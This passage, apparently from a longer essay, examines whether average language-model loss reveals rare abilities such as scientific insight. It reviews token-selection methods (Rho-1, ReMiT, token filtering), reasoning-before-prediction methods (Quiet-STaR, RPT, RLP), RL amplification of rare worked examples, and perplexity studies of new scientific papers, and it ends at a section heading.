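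The Decoder presents raising a skill's frequency in the training data as a practical alternative to building larger models. Going from one planted example per batch to ten would return the task to the range where models of all sizes followed the same curve, and would take only 36 more tokens per batch, less than one hundred-thousandth of the text.

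## Rho-1 and training only on selected tokens

A developer who wants a model to learn a rare skill can add examples of it to the training text, or keep the same text and change how much each token counts in the loss. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) took the second approach in *Not All Tokens Are What You Need for Pretraining*, with models called Rho-1. They scored every token in the training text and ignored the loss on low-scoring tokens. The models did much better on mathematics tests but got worse at predicting the ignored tokens, so the experiment tests whether ability can improve without a matching fall in the average loss.

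### Four patterns of loss

The team first recorded how the loss on individual tokens changes in ordinary training. They continued pretraining TinyLlama-1B, an open model with 1.1 billion parameters, on 15 billion tokens of OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. After every billion tokens, they measured the loss on each of about 320,000 validation tokens. They fitted a straight line to each token's losses and sorted the tokens by how much the line rose or fell. They repeated the analysis with Mistral-7B, a larger open model.

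| Pattern | Rule | TinyLlama-1B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | The line drops by more than 0.2 nats | 26% | 28% |
| Rising | The line climbs by more than 0.2 nats | 12% | 13% |
| Steady and low | Smaller change, final loss no higher than the average token's | 51% | 51% |
| Steady and high | Smaller change, final loss above the average token's | 11% | 8% |

The average loss fell smoothly even though the loss on about 12% of tokens rose. If the loss fell by an average of 1 nat on the 26% of tokens that improved and rose by an average of 0.5 nats on the 12% that got worse (both changes are invented figures), the overall average would fall by 0.26 − 0.06 = 0.20 nats. Someone who saw only that average couldn't tell that the model had become worse at predicting about an eighth of the text.

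### Excess loss

To choose the tokens worth training on, Lin and colleagues used a reference model. For mathematics, they trained it on 500 million tokens of high-quality text, partly written by GPT models and partly curated by hand. The reference model and the model they wanted to improve started from the same base model. The score of a token is its excess loss:

excess loss = loss under the model in training − loss under the reference model

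A high score means that a model which has studied the curated text predicts the token much better. The token is therefore probably learnable and similar to the curated material. In each batch, the team kept the fraction k of tokens with the highest scores and averaged the loss over those alone:

L = −(1 / kN) · Σ ln p(selected token | all the tokens before it)

Here N is the number of tokens in the batch, and k was 60 percent for TinyLlama and 70 percent for Mistral. The model still uses the other tokens as context, but their losses don't affect its parameter updates.

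The example below applies the rule to a batch of five tokens with invented losses. With k at 60 percent, the model trains on three of them.

| Token | Model in training | Reference model | Excess loss | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "47" after "35 + 12 =" | 2.50 | 0.40 | 2.10 | yes |
| "Therefore" at the start of a step | 1.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | yes |
| "of" in "the sum of" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | yes |
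| The answer to a previously unsolved problem | 5.00 | 4.98 | 0.02 | no |
| A digit in a web page's time stamp | 2.40 | 2.50 | −0.10 | no |

Ordinary training would lower the average loss over all five tokens, which is 2.36 nats. Rho-1's training lowers the average over the three selected tokens, which is 1.47 nats. The answer to the unsolved problem accounts for 42 percent of the first average and none of the second.

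### Gains on mathematics tests

Lin and colleagues compared Rho-1 with the same base models after ordinary training on the same 15 billion tokens. Each prompt included a few worked examples before the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Test | TinyLlama, ordinary | TinyLlama, selected | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 6.4 | 29.8 | 42.9 | 66.9 |
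| MATH (competition problems) | 2.4 | 14.0 | 22.2 | 31.0 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics part | 23.0 | 24.7 | 52.6 | 54.6 |
| Average of nine tests | 21.6 | 38.1 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

The average rose by 16.5 points for TinyLlama and 10.4 for Mistral. The team also trained TinyLlama on 80 billion tokens of general text, code and mathematics, using a reference model trained on instruction data. In this run, selection raised the average over 15 tests by 6.8 points, with the largest gains in code and mathematics.

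Much of Rho-1's advantage in mathematics disappeared after the team fine-tuned the models on 69,000 solutions, many of which used a programming tool. At 1B, its lead on GSM8K shrank from 23.4 points to 8.0, and its lead on MATH from 11.6 to 2.2. At 7B, its lead on GSM8K shrank from 24.0 to 3.8. The fine-tuned models could run code, so the two sets of scores are not strictly comparable. Still, the ordinary models seem to have learned from a fairly small set of worked solutions much of what Rho-1 had learned through token selection.

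### Loss on selected and unselected tokens

In a shorter run of 4 billion tokens, the team tracked the loss on selected and unselected tokens separately. Loss on the selected tokens fell more with Rho-1 than with ordinary training. So did loss on MetaMath, a collection of mathematics problems with solutions, which the team used as a stand-in for the tests. Rho-1's loss on the unselected tokens rose significantly.

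They then compared both losses with average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH after 2, 5, 8, 11 and 14 billion tokens. Accuracy improved as the loss on selected tokens fell and the loss on unselected tokens rose. Judging by the scales of their charts, the selected loss fell by roughly 0.12 nats and the unselected loss rose by roughly 0.16. With 60 percent of tokens selected, the change in the average over all tokens would be about

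0.6 × (−0.12) + 0.4 × 0.16 = −0.008 nats

Over the same stretch, accuracy rose from roughly 5 percent to about 22 percent. These figures are estimates from charts, and the selected tokens change as the model learns, so even the sign of the total is uncertain. But an average that hardly moved would not have shown that accuracy had roughly quadrupled. Epoch AI's method would assign nearly the same horizon to the models at the start and end of the run.

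Du and colleagues found a common curve between loss and exam scores, which is consistent with this because all their models trained on every token. Average loss correlated with ability in those models, but Rho-1's training method broke the correlation by improving predictions of some tokens at the expense of others.

Lin and colleagues go further and suggest that training on unselected tokens may harm performance. The comparison of checkpoints cannot establish this, because anything that changed steadily during the run would correlate with accuracy. The rise in unselected loss may simply be a side effect of not training on those tokens. The formula they fitted to the data is also puzzling:

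accuracy = log(a · L + c)

Rho-1 reports a positive value of a for selected tokens and a negative value for unselected ones. If L is the loss, these signs imply the opposite of the relationship the paper describes, so L may stand for the fall in loss, or the signs may be reversed.

### Whether the selected tokens carry insight

Rho-1 shows that the average loss can miss a large change in ability. It does not show that this ability depends on a handful of tokens, because the selected tokens make up most of the text. The team tested different values of k and found that selecting about 60 percent of tokens worked well. Only 26 percent of validation tokens had a falling loss in ordinary training, so if the training text had a similar mix, more than half of the selected tokens came from the other three groups.

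If 1 token in 100,000 carries insight, as in the earlier illustration, these tokens would be only 1 in 60,000 of the selected tokens even if all of them were selected. They would affect the average loss on selected tokens almost as little as they affect the ordinary average. The validation set of 320,000 tokens would contain about three of them.

The curated text also resembled the tests. It included MetaMath, a set of problems rewritten from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH. Selection therefore steered the model toward web text that looked like the test questions, and the "downstream" loss on MetaMath partly measured how well this steering worked. Consistent with this, Mistral gained 24 points on GSM8K but only 2 on MMLU's science and mathematics questions. Both tests also differ greatly from discovery, since their questions all have known answers.

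The scoring rule would probably score a new conclusion as if it were noise. Lin and colleagues attribute the steady, high losses mostly to inherently unpredictable text. When they examined tokens whose losses fluctuated without settling, they found mostly messy material, such as gibberish, custom symbols, timetables and bibliographic references. Their explanation is probably right for nearly all of the steady-high tokens. But these tokens make up 11 percent of the text, which is 11,000 times the assumed share of insight tokens, so the explanation could be wrong for every insight token and still be right about the group as a whole.

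The reference model can't predict a result that its curated text does not prepare it for, so the excess loss on that result is close to zero. This happens in the worked batch, where the rule ranks the word "of" above the answer to an unsolved problem. Once a textbook that explains the result is added to the curated text, the reference loss on the result drops and the rule starts to select it. The method can therefore help a model learn old discoveries, but it can't pick out a new one unless the reference model can already predict it.

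### Selection without curated text

Lin and colleagues also tested selection without the curated text. They trained the reference model on OpenWebMath itself, then kept the tokens with the lowest loss, those with the lowest entropy (where the model's prediction was least uncertain), or those that met both criteria.

| Tokens used | Share of text | GSM8K | MATH | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
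| All | 100% | 6.3 | 2.6 | 21.5 |
| Low reference loss | 70% | 6.7 | 4.6 | 23.9 |
| Low uncertainty | 70% | 7.0 | 4.8 | 23.0 |
| Both | 60% | 7.1 | 5.0 | 24.8 |

The best result is 3.3 points above ordinary training. The team tried 21 settings, so the best result is probably partly due to luck, but 19 of them beat ordinary training. The other two used only half of the tokens.

On GSM8K, selection raised the score from 6.3 to 7.1 without curated text and from 6.4 to 29.8 with it, so most of the larger gain came from what the curated text added. The smaller gain came from a rule that discards hard-to-predict tokens, which would include most new conclusions. A model trained this way could therefore score better on school mathematics without learning anything from those conclusions.

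The reference model's ability also appears to matter, because a weak reference model cannot identify much that a stronger model still has to learn. When the team used a TinyLlama reference to select tokens for Llama-2-7B, a much larger model, the average score on nine tests rose only from 43.5 to 44.4.

### Later tests of Rho-1

Three later studies compared their own methods with both ordinary training and Rho-1's selection rule. *ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on a general mix of text. *MuCPT* (Tian, Mao and colleagues, 2025) continued training Qwen models on text about music and tested them on facts about songs and artists. *ReMiT* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) worked with three open models near the end of their pretraining. The scores below are average percentages, and each study used its own tests.

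| Study | Model | Ordinary training | Rho-1 selection | The study's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bal and colleagues | GPT-2, 124M | 38.5 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
| Tian and colleagues | Qwen, 1.5B | 44.4 | 47.6 | 52.6 |
| Tian and colleagues | Qwen, 7B | 55.0 | 57.0 | 61.2 |
| Huang and colleagues | OLMo-1B | 22.4 | 23.1 | 27.6 |
| Huang and colleagues | SmolLM3-3B | 41.1 | 39.8 | 43.0 |
| Huang and colleagues | Youtu-LLM-2B | 36.8 | 32.2 | 38.6 |

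Rho-1's rule helped in three cases, made no difference in one and hurt in two. None of the gains is close to the original gain of 16.5 points. The music test has 500 questions, so the 2-point gain at 7B is ten more correct answers.

These studies differed from the original experiment in ways that may explain their weaker results. Bal and colleagues trained their models from scratch, while Lin and colleagues started from models that were already extensively pretrained. *ReMiT* used text that was already of high quality, so there may have been less noise to remove. Huang and colleagues blame the selection rule itself, arguing that dropping tokens breaks up the meaning of a passage and weakens the training signal. Researchers who test a rival method also have less reason to tune the older one. Even so, selection by excess loss is not a dependable way to improve a model, and its success seems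 to depend on a reference model trained on text that suits the tests.

The methods also differ in how they treat hard tokens. Bal and colleagues discard the easiest 5 to 20 percent of tokens and train on the rest, including those with the highest losses. Tian and colleagues divide each token's loss by its loss under a reference model, so tokens with a high reference loss count for less. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) describes a fine-tuning method that weights tokens by the model's confidence, and reports a rise in average accuracy from 15.92 to 31.58 percent. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) proposes weights based on word statistics alone. According to the overview in *AlphaToken* (2026), most methods that select or reweight tokens use local signals such as loss or probability. These signals alone do not separate insight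 from error, because a new theorem and a misprint can both be improbable.

### ReMiT and a reference model trained by reinforcement learning

*ReMiT* replaces the reference model trained on curated text with one already trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. The method applies to mid-training, the last part of pretraining, when developers switch to higher-quality text and quickly lower the learning rate.

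Huang and colleagues calculate each token's excess loss relative to this reference model and subtract the average excess loss of the passage. If z is the result, the token's weight is

w = 2 / (1 + e^(−z))

with a minimum of 0.8 and a maximum of 1.2. A token with an average excess loss has a weight of 1. A token 0.2 nats above the average has a weight of 1.10, and anything more than about 0.41 nats above it has the maximum. No token drops out, and none counts more than one and a half times as much as another.

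These modest weights raised OLMo-1B's average over ten tests by 5.2 points and its GSM8K score from 48.1 to 61.6 percent. The other two models gained just under 2 points. OLMo-1B kept an advantage of about 3 points after all the later stages of training.

The reinforcement-learned model was much better than the base model on only a few tokens. Many of these were connecting words such as "Therefore" and "So", or verbs such as "Adding" that begin a step in an argument. These tokens are closer to scientific reasoning than anything in Rho-1's scoring rule, because they mark where a derivation moves forward. But a model can predict "Therefore" without being able to work out what follows from the previous line. Some of the difference may also be stylistic, since models trained to solve problems tend to spell out their steps.

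GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is the closest of the ten tests to research. The score rose from 22.5 to 24.6 percent on OLMo-1B and from 27.9 to 29.7 percent on Youtu-LLM-2B, but fell from 26.3 to 26.1 percent on SmolLM3-3B. Random guessing among the four options gives 25 percent, so these small models show little sign of better scientific knowledge.

Reinforcement learning offers a way around one of Rho-1's limits, because a reference model can acquire skills that no curated text demonstrates. Huang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to their improved OLMo model, then used it as the reference for a second round of mid-training, and performance rose again. If further rounds kept producing better reasoners, excess loss could identify steps that earlier reference models would have missed. So far the evidence comes from models with at most 3 billion parameters and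 from problems with known answers.

### Removing a subject from the loss

Rathi and Radford (2026) ran the reverse experiment in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used a classifier to find medical tokens in educational web text, then trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters without the loss on those tokens. In one version the model could still read the medical tokens as context, and in another a placeholder replaced them.

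The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, but did not do noticeably worse on biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. Their loss on medical articles was as high as that of an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When Rathi and Radford removed whole documents instead of single tokens, the fraction was about one thirtieth.

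This is stronger causal evidence than Rho-1's comparison of checkpoints, because the researchers chose which tokens to remove and then observed which ability was missing. A forecaster who measured these models' loss only on non-medical text would have seen little of the gap.

The gap also widened with scale. Larger models learned more about everything else, but this did not make up for the missing medical training. Average loss can correlate with an ability only if training also improves that ability, and here training largely did not improve medical ability.

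Medicine is much easier to target than insight because it has its own vocabulary, fills many whole documents and can be recognised by a small classifier. The tokens that carry a discovery are scattered across every field, and a model that never trained on them might still infer some of them from the surrounding argument.

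## Reasoning before predicting the hard tokens

Selecting tokens changes which predictions a model learns from, but the model still makes each prediction in a single step. A model can also reason before it predicts. It writes some text of its own, often called a thought, and then predicts the next token from both the context and the thought.

Reasoning can lower the loss on only some tokens. If a model already gives the right token a probability of 0.99, even perfect reasoning lowers the loss by just 0.01 nats. If the token is the outcome of a measurement, reasoning about the earlier text can't determine it. Reasoning can help most with tokens that follow from the context but take more steps to derive than the model can perform in one prediction, such as those in the next line of a derivation. Reasoning that raises the probability of such a token from 0.05 to 0.60 lowers its loss by 2.5 nats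 (ln 12).

In *Quiet-STaR*, Zelikman, Harik and colleagues (2024) point out that thoughts would not help a model that already predicted text optimally. Reasoning can therefore remove only reducible loss.

### Quiet-STaR and the distribution of gains

Zelikman and colleagues continued training Mistral 7B on OpenWebMath, the mathematical web pages that Lin and colleagues also used for Rho-1. After every token in a passage, the model writes several alternative thoughts of a fixed length, each between two learned markers. A small added network then sets the weight of the prediction made after a thought relative to the ordinary prediction. Without this network, the model quickly learned to ignore its thoughts.

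Reinforcement learning makes useful thoughts more likely. The reward for a thought is the log-probability the model assigns to the next few tokens of the real text after that thought, minus the average for all thoughts at that position. Scoring several tokens at once makes the reward depend less on the exact next word and more on the meaning of the text that follows.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions. The team did not fine-tune the model on either test.

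| Model | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B before this training | 5.9 | 36.3 |
| Trained with thoughts on general web text (C4) | 8.1 | 42.6 |
| Trained with thoughts on OpenWebMath | 10.9 | 47.2 |

Longer thoughts gave larger gains. Extra computation alone probably doesn't explain the gains, because in earlier work, adding a "pause" token with no content raised accuracy by only 2 points on CommonsenseQA and lowered it on GSM8K. That work started from a weaker model, though, so the comparison is rough.

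On average, the model improved little at predicting arbitrary tokens. Thoughts left most tokens unaffected but made a small fraction of hard ones much easier to predict. In a passage that Zelikman and colleagues inspected, thoughts helped most where the model had to recall relevant information, for example to name the applicable theorem or begin the next step of a proof. These tokens resemble the derivation steps in the middle definition of "research-relevant", although the mathematics was already known.

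The paper does not report the change in average loss. If thoughts lowered the loss by 0.5 nats on 2 percent of tokens and did not change it on the others (both figures are invented), the average would fall by 0.01 nats. A drop of that size would be easy to overlook on a training curve, even if GSM8K accuracy nearly doubled.

### Reinforcement Pre-Training and its filter for hard tokens

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler reward. The model reasons, then guesses how the text continues. The reward is 1 if the guess exactly matches the start of the real continuation and ends at a token boundary, and 0 otherwise.

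They applied this method to a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason, using 4,428 competition problems with solutions. Since many tokens need no reasoning, they first removed the easy ones. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to calculate the entropy of its prediction at each position, which is high when the model gives several continuations similar probabilities. They then trained only on positions where the entropy was above a threshold.

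They tested the result on held-out solutions at three levels of entropy. The table gives the percentage of tokens each model guessed correctly.

| Method | Entropy above 0.5 | Above 1.0 | Above 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no reasoning | 41.6 | 29.5 | 20.4 |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Trained model, reasoning first | 45.1 | 33.6 | 23.8 |

Before training, reasoning made the guesses much worse, presumably because the model had learned to solve problems rather than guess the next word of a document. After training, reasoning beat direct prediction by 3 to 4 points. Even the easiest group excludes every token with an entropy below 0.5, so these figures don't show how much accuracy improved over all tokens.

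They also don't show whether the loss fell. Suppose a text continues with "hence" 60 percent of the time and "so" 40 percent of the time. A model maximises this reward by always guessing "hence". If it gave "hence" a probability of 0.99 and "so" 0.01, its average loss would be 1.85 nats, compared with 0.67 for a model that gave them 0.60 and 0.40. A model's reward could therefore increase even as its loss rose.

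When both models reasoned before answering, the trained model scored 2.9 points higher than the original on SuperGPQA and 2.2 points higher on MMLU-Pro, two broad sets of exam questions. On 200 other questions with checkable answers, its score rose from 51.2 to 56.3 percent. When Dong and colleagues instead continued ordinary next-token training on the same solutions, the score fell to 10.7 percent. That training presumably lowered the loss on the solutions while making the model less likely to reason at length, but the team did not report the loss.

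### RLP and a reward measured in nats

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, a method developed at NVIDIA, reward a thought by how much it lowers the loss on the next token:

reward = ln p(next token | context, thought) − ln p̄(next token | context)

The second term comes from a version of the model that uses a slowly updated average of its recent parameters and predicts without generating a thought first. If a thought raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.20, the reward is 1.39 nats. A thought that lowers the probability has a negative reward.

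Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that this reward, averaged over all positions, equals the average loss without thoughts minus the average loss with them. Their method therefore improves an average loss directly, which the all-or-nothing reward in *Reinforcement Pre-Training* does not.

It also needs no filter. The model writes 16 thoughts at a position and learns from the differences between their rewards. On an easy token, every useful thought has a reward close to zero, so there is little to learn. The model still spends computation on thoughts about easy tokens. To limit the total computation, the team applied the reward to only one randomly chosen token per document.

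They used the method to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small open model, on a billion tokens of text that included academic papers, mathematics textbooks and web pages. The table compares the method with ordinary training on the same text.

| Test | Before | Ordinary training | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition mathematics) | 48.5 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| GSM8K | 54.2 | 72.9 | 74.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | 28.2 | 27.8 | 34.6 |
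| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 25.3 | 26.3 | 28.3 |

Ordinary training produced nearly all the gain in mathematics. RLP's advantage was clearest on MMLU-Pro, where ordinary training did not help. Writing thoughts takes far more computation than reading text, so the team ran another comparison in which ordinary training used 35 times as much text. RLP still scored higher on average, with 43.4 percent compared with 38.0 percent.

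For a 12-billion-parameter model, the average score rose from 42.8 to 61.3 percent, but the lead shrank to less than 3 points after both versions went through the same fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Some of the initial gain may have come from learning to give answers in the expected form. An earlier checkpoint of the same model scored 11.6 percent on MMLU, well below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options, so it must often have failed to give a valid answer.

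Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared the two reward schemes on the small Qwen model. RLP led by 1.7 points when both used the same text, and by about 7 points when both also applied the reward to the same number of tokens. Dong and colleagues' method may have been at a disadvantage because this base model, unlike the one they used, had not learned to reason beforehand.

### Loss with and without thoughts

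RLP's loss measurements suggest that reasoning can noticeably lower the average loss. The small Qwen model's loss fell from 1.77 to 1.50 nats on Wikipedia text and from 1.06 to 0.86 on a reasoning dataset. These drops are four to five times as large as Open-1B's over the second half of its training, when its loss fell by 0.05 nats.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues attribute the improvement to the thoughts, so the trained model probably wrote thoughts during this test. They do not say how often it did so or whether the original model could too. If only the trained model used thoughts, the drop combines the effects of training and of thinking at test time.

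Thought length may explain part of the difference between the RLP and Quiet-STaR results. Quiet-STaR used 16-token thoughts in its C4 run, while RLP allowed up to 2,048 tokens. Longer thoughts might help predict many more tokens. If so, Quiet-STaR's gains were concentrated on a few hard tokens partly because its thoughts were so short.

Developers normally track the loss without thoughts, since measuring the loss with thoughts takes far more compute. Scoring a million test tokens with one 2,048-token thought each would require the model to write about 2 billion tokens. A forecaster who sees only the loss without thoughts could miss a large gain in reasoning, whether or not the loss with thoughts has fallen. Developers can also add reasoning ability after pretraining ends, as OpenAI did with o3-mini.

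Some later methods could change how much of the gain appears in ordinary loss. *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025) trains a model in stages, ending with reinforcement learning that teaches it to predict without thoughts again, so any benefit that survived would also lower the ordinary loss. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026), a teacher model first adds thoughts to pretraining text. A second model learns to imitate these thoughts, then uses reinforcement learning to improve its own, predicting a whole stretch of text after each one. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (2026) proposes a training objective that would reserve long thoughts for difficult passages. If it worked, longer thoughts would show where a text requires reasoning.

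### Amplifying rare worked examples

The methods above create reasoning that the original text leaves out. Some text includes the full reasoning, but perhaps too rarely for a model to write it out by default. In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) study whether reinforcement learning can make a model do so more often.

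The main task is to multiply a list of numbers, each either 1 or −1. For the list 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, a short example gives only the answer, −1. A long example gives the running products 1, −1, 1, 1, −1. Each step of a long example is easy to learn, but predicting the answer in one step is believed to require a number of examples that grows exponentially with the list's length.

Let p be the share of long examples. After next-token training, the model writes a correct long answer with probability p and otherwise guesses, so it is right with probability

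p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2

A model that always chooses the most probable next token (greedy decoding) does no better than guessing when p is below one third. Its most probable first token is the first number in the list, which begins every long answer and is also the answer in half of the short examples. Given that token, the chance that a long answer follows is 2p/(1 + p), which is below one half when p is below one third, so the model stops after one token and is right half the time. In one experiment with lists of 50 numbers and p at 25 percent, transformers (the usual architecture for language models) still did no better than chance after about 10 million examples.

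Reinforcement learning then rewards correct answers. In its simplest version, the model trains only on those of its own answers that are correct. All the long ones pass, but only half of the short ones, so the new share of long answers is

p / (p + (1 − p)/2) = 2p/(1 + p)

This doubles the odds of a long answer in every round. The table applies the rule to several starting shares.

| Initial share of long examples | Rounds until the share exceeds one third |
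|---|---|
| 25% | 1 |
| 1% | 6 |
| 0.1% | 9 |
| 0.001%, or 1 in 100,000 | 16 |

Accuracy under greedy decoding then jumps from 50 to 100 percent. The transformers improved just as abruptly once Tsilivis and colleagues switched to reinforcement learning, although switching too early in training could fail.

In this idealised case, average loss is a misleading guide to the ability, because loss on the original data rises as accuracy improves. After next-token training, the model gives long and short answers in the same proportions as the data, which is the best mix for prediction. If one round raises the share of long answers from 25 to 40 percent, greedy accuracy doubles, but the average loss on the original mixture rises by about 0.05 nats per example.

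Later training can therefore amplify worked-out reasoning that is too rare to shape a model's usual answers, provided the model has learned it. Tsilivis and colleagues prove that the procedure is efficient for their task unless long examples become exponentially rare as the lists grow. But a model that writes a long answer once in 100,000 attempts would need a huge number of attempts in the first rounds to produce anything to reward.

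In experiments on multiplication, small models trained from scratch on examples that mostly didn't show the working almost never succeeded under greedy decoding, but reinforcement learning usually raised their accuracy quickly. It failed for seven-digit numbers when only 10 percent of the examples showed the working, because in all three runs the models had not learned to follow the long worked examples. The same limit would apply to the smallest OLMo models, which failed to learn the rarest planted tasks.

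Tsilivis and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, an open model, on GSM8K with only 5 percent of the solutions worked out. With reinforcement learning, it quickly matched the accuracy of a model fine-tuned on full solutions, then improved further. Its later solutions differed from the training examples, and they suspect it was using knowledge from pretraining. This hints that amplification can go beyond copying a rare format, but the problems still had known answers to check against, which new scientific claims often lack.

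### Uncertain tokens in a model's own reasoning

The gains from reinforcement learning may depend on few tokens. According to *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), a minority of high-entropy tokens drives effective reinforcement learning for reasoning. The model writes these tokens itself, so they don't contribute to a pretraining loss measured on human text. Even if an ability depended entirely on them, that would not imply that a similar minority of tokens matters in scientific papers.

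A high-entropy token in a model's worked solution may be a choice between two ways to continue the argument, while in a paper it may be an author's name or a measured value. Dong and colleagues apply their entropy filter to human-written solutions, where it can select an arbitrary choice of wording as easily as the decisive step of a proof.

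## How surprising new scientific papers and their results are to language models

Papers published after a model's training ended are a cleaner test of how the model handles discoveries, because it cannot have memorised them. Zhang and Evans (2025), in *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, measured perplexity on the abstracts of more than 2 million such papers. Their results are also relevant to the objection, raised against Epoch AI's forecast, that significant papers lie outside the distribution of existing ones.

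### Abstracts from after the training cutoff

Zhang and Evans used five open models. GPT-2 scored only a set of older papers with known review times. The other four, OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B, scored papers from spring 2023 onwards and ranked them almost identically, with rank correlations between 0.93 and 0.98.

To check whether perplexity reflects scientific surprise, Zhang and Evans collected 33 papers behind the items on three lists of notable science from 2024, compiled by *Nature*, *Physics World* and *Chemical & Engineering News*. The table compares the average perplexity of these papers with that of all papers in the natural and social sciences.

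| Model | Papers on the lists | All papers | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 18.70 | 13.62 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-7B | 14.31 | 10.58 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.79 | 9.19 | 0.45 |
| DeepSeek-LLM-7B | 13.30 | 10.42 | 0.44 |

They also asked 11 scholars from different fields to name surprising and unsurprising papers. The surprising ones had perplexity 0.92 to 1.31 standard deviations higher, but the scholars named only 33 surprising papers and 20 unsurprising ones.

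Other effects were much smaller. At seven AI conferences, the perplexity of 127 award-winning papers was 0.20 to 0.28 standard deviations higher than that of the rest. The test statistics imply that a randomly chosen winner had higher perplexity than a randomly chosen other paper 56 to 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation between perplexity and reviewers' average ratings was between 0.03 and 0.07, so perplexity accounted for at most half a percent of the variation in ratings. Even a correlation of 0.03 is statistically significant in a sample of nearly 8,000 papers.

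High perplexity was associated with both success and failure, so a high loss doesn't distinguish a discovery from a mistake. The average loss is the logarithm of perplexity. Assuming that Zhang and Evans used natural logarithms, each additional nat of loss per token multiplied a paper's odds of appearing in the top 5 percent of journals by at least 1.72 and its odds of appearing in the bottom 5 percent by at least 1.65. Papers that journals later retracted had above-average perplexity on all four models. On Llama-3-8B, they averaged 11.99, slightly more than the papers on the lists of notable science.

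In the arts and humanities, higher perplexity was associated with less prestigious journals and fewer citations. With each additional nat of log perplexity, a paper's odds of appearing in a top journal fell to a third or less, and its odds of appearing in a bottom one rose to at least 3.5 times what they were. Zhang and Evans conclude that science rewards surprise, unlike humanistic scholarship. Unidiomatic English might also contribute, since it raises perplexity and may count against a paper more in fields where the writing is a large part of the work.

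### Surprising words and surprising results

Perplexity covers every word of an abstract, and most of the gap between notable and ordinary papers cannot come from their conclusions. On OLMo-7B, the difference between perplexities of 14.31 and 10.58 is about 0.30 nats per token, or 75 nats over a 250-token abstract. If three words state the new conclusion and each adds 3 nats of loss, they account for 9 of the 75 nats. The other 66 must come from unusual subjects, vocabulary and phrasing.

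Zhang and Evans give the example of an abstract on glass-forming materials that proposes a "distortions-sensitive" analysis. Llama-3-8B gave the token "distort" a probability of about 2 in a million, which is a loss of 13.1 nats. The glass researchers chose the phrase as a name for their method, so even a reader who understood glass perfectly might not predict it. Zhang and Evans also traced perplexity word by word through eight abstracts. It was higher in the methods than in the findings in five of them, and the reverse was true in the other three.

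They tested the effect of wording by replacing up to ten words in each of 1,000 abstracts with synonyms. The typical change in perplexity was below half a standard deviation, which they take as evidence that perplexity measures meaning more than phrasing. But half a standard deviation is larger than the gap for award winners, and about as large as the gap for the papers on the lists under two of the four models. Random changes of wording would average out over many papers, but a habit that notable papers share, such as coining terms, would still shift their average perplexity.

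A paper's subject also affects its perplexity. Papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health had lower perplexity than others, and words such as "follow", "compare" and "normal" were typical of low-perplexity abstracts. Medical abstracts often follow a fixed format, which makes them easy to predict whatever they report. Zhang and Evans controlled for field when they studied journals, but the comparison with the lists of notable science uses raw averages.

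Text is also harder to predict when it is newer than a model's training data. In *Mind the Gap* (2021), researchers trained models on equal amounts of text from progressively earlier periods and tested them all on text from 2018 and 2019. Perplexity kept rising as the gap between training and test dates grew. A new paper mentions recent events, instruments and compounds that the model has never seen, which raise the loss even if the result is routine.

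Zhang and Evans expect perplexity to become a better measure of scientific surprise as models improve. But among their own models, the smallest separated surprising from ordinary papers most clearly, and Llama-3-8B, the largest, was the weakest at predicting reviewers' uncertain language. They tested only four models, which also differ in training data, so their results can't establish whether better models make perplexity a better measure.

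### Results that nothing in the text determines

Even the loss on the conclusion alone is ambiguous, because it combines a reducible part, which comes from missing insight, with an irreducible one.

Suppose an experiment has two possible outcomes, and an ideal forecaster knows all existing science and has read the description of the method. The table shows the forecaster's average loss at different levels of confidence, assuming the confidence is justified, and how much lower this is than the 0.69 nats for a coin toss.

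| Ideal forecaster's confidence | Loss that remains | Loss that insight removes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 99% | 0.06 | 0.64 |

We can't tell from a loss of 0.61 nats on such results which row of the table applies, because the model might already be perfect or might be missing nearly everything there is to know. Experiments tend to be worth running because existing knowledge doesn't settle their outcome, so many new results probably belong in the upper rows.

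*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (2024) proposes a way to tell whether a small model is uncertain about a token because it lacks knowledge or because the token is inherently unpredictable. The researchers give the same text to a much larger model. If the larger model is confident, they attribute the small model's uncertainty to missing knowledge. If both are uncertain, they treat the token as approximately unpredictable, while acknowledging that the larger model may also lack knowledge. This approximation is sensible for most text, but like Rho-1's scoring rule, it would class a discovery as noise if no existing model could predict it.

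### Paired abstracts

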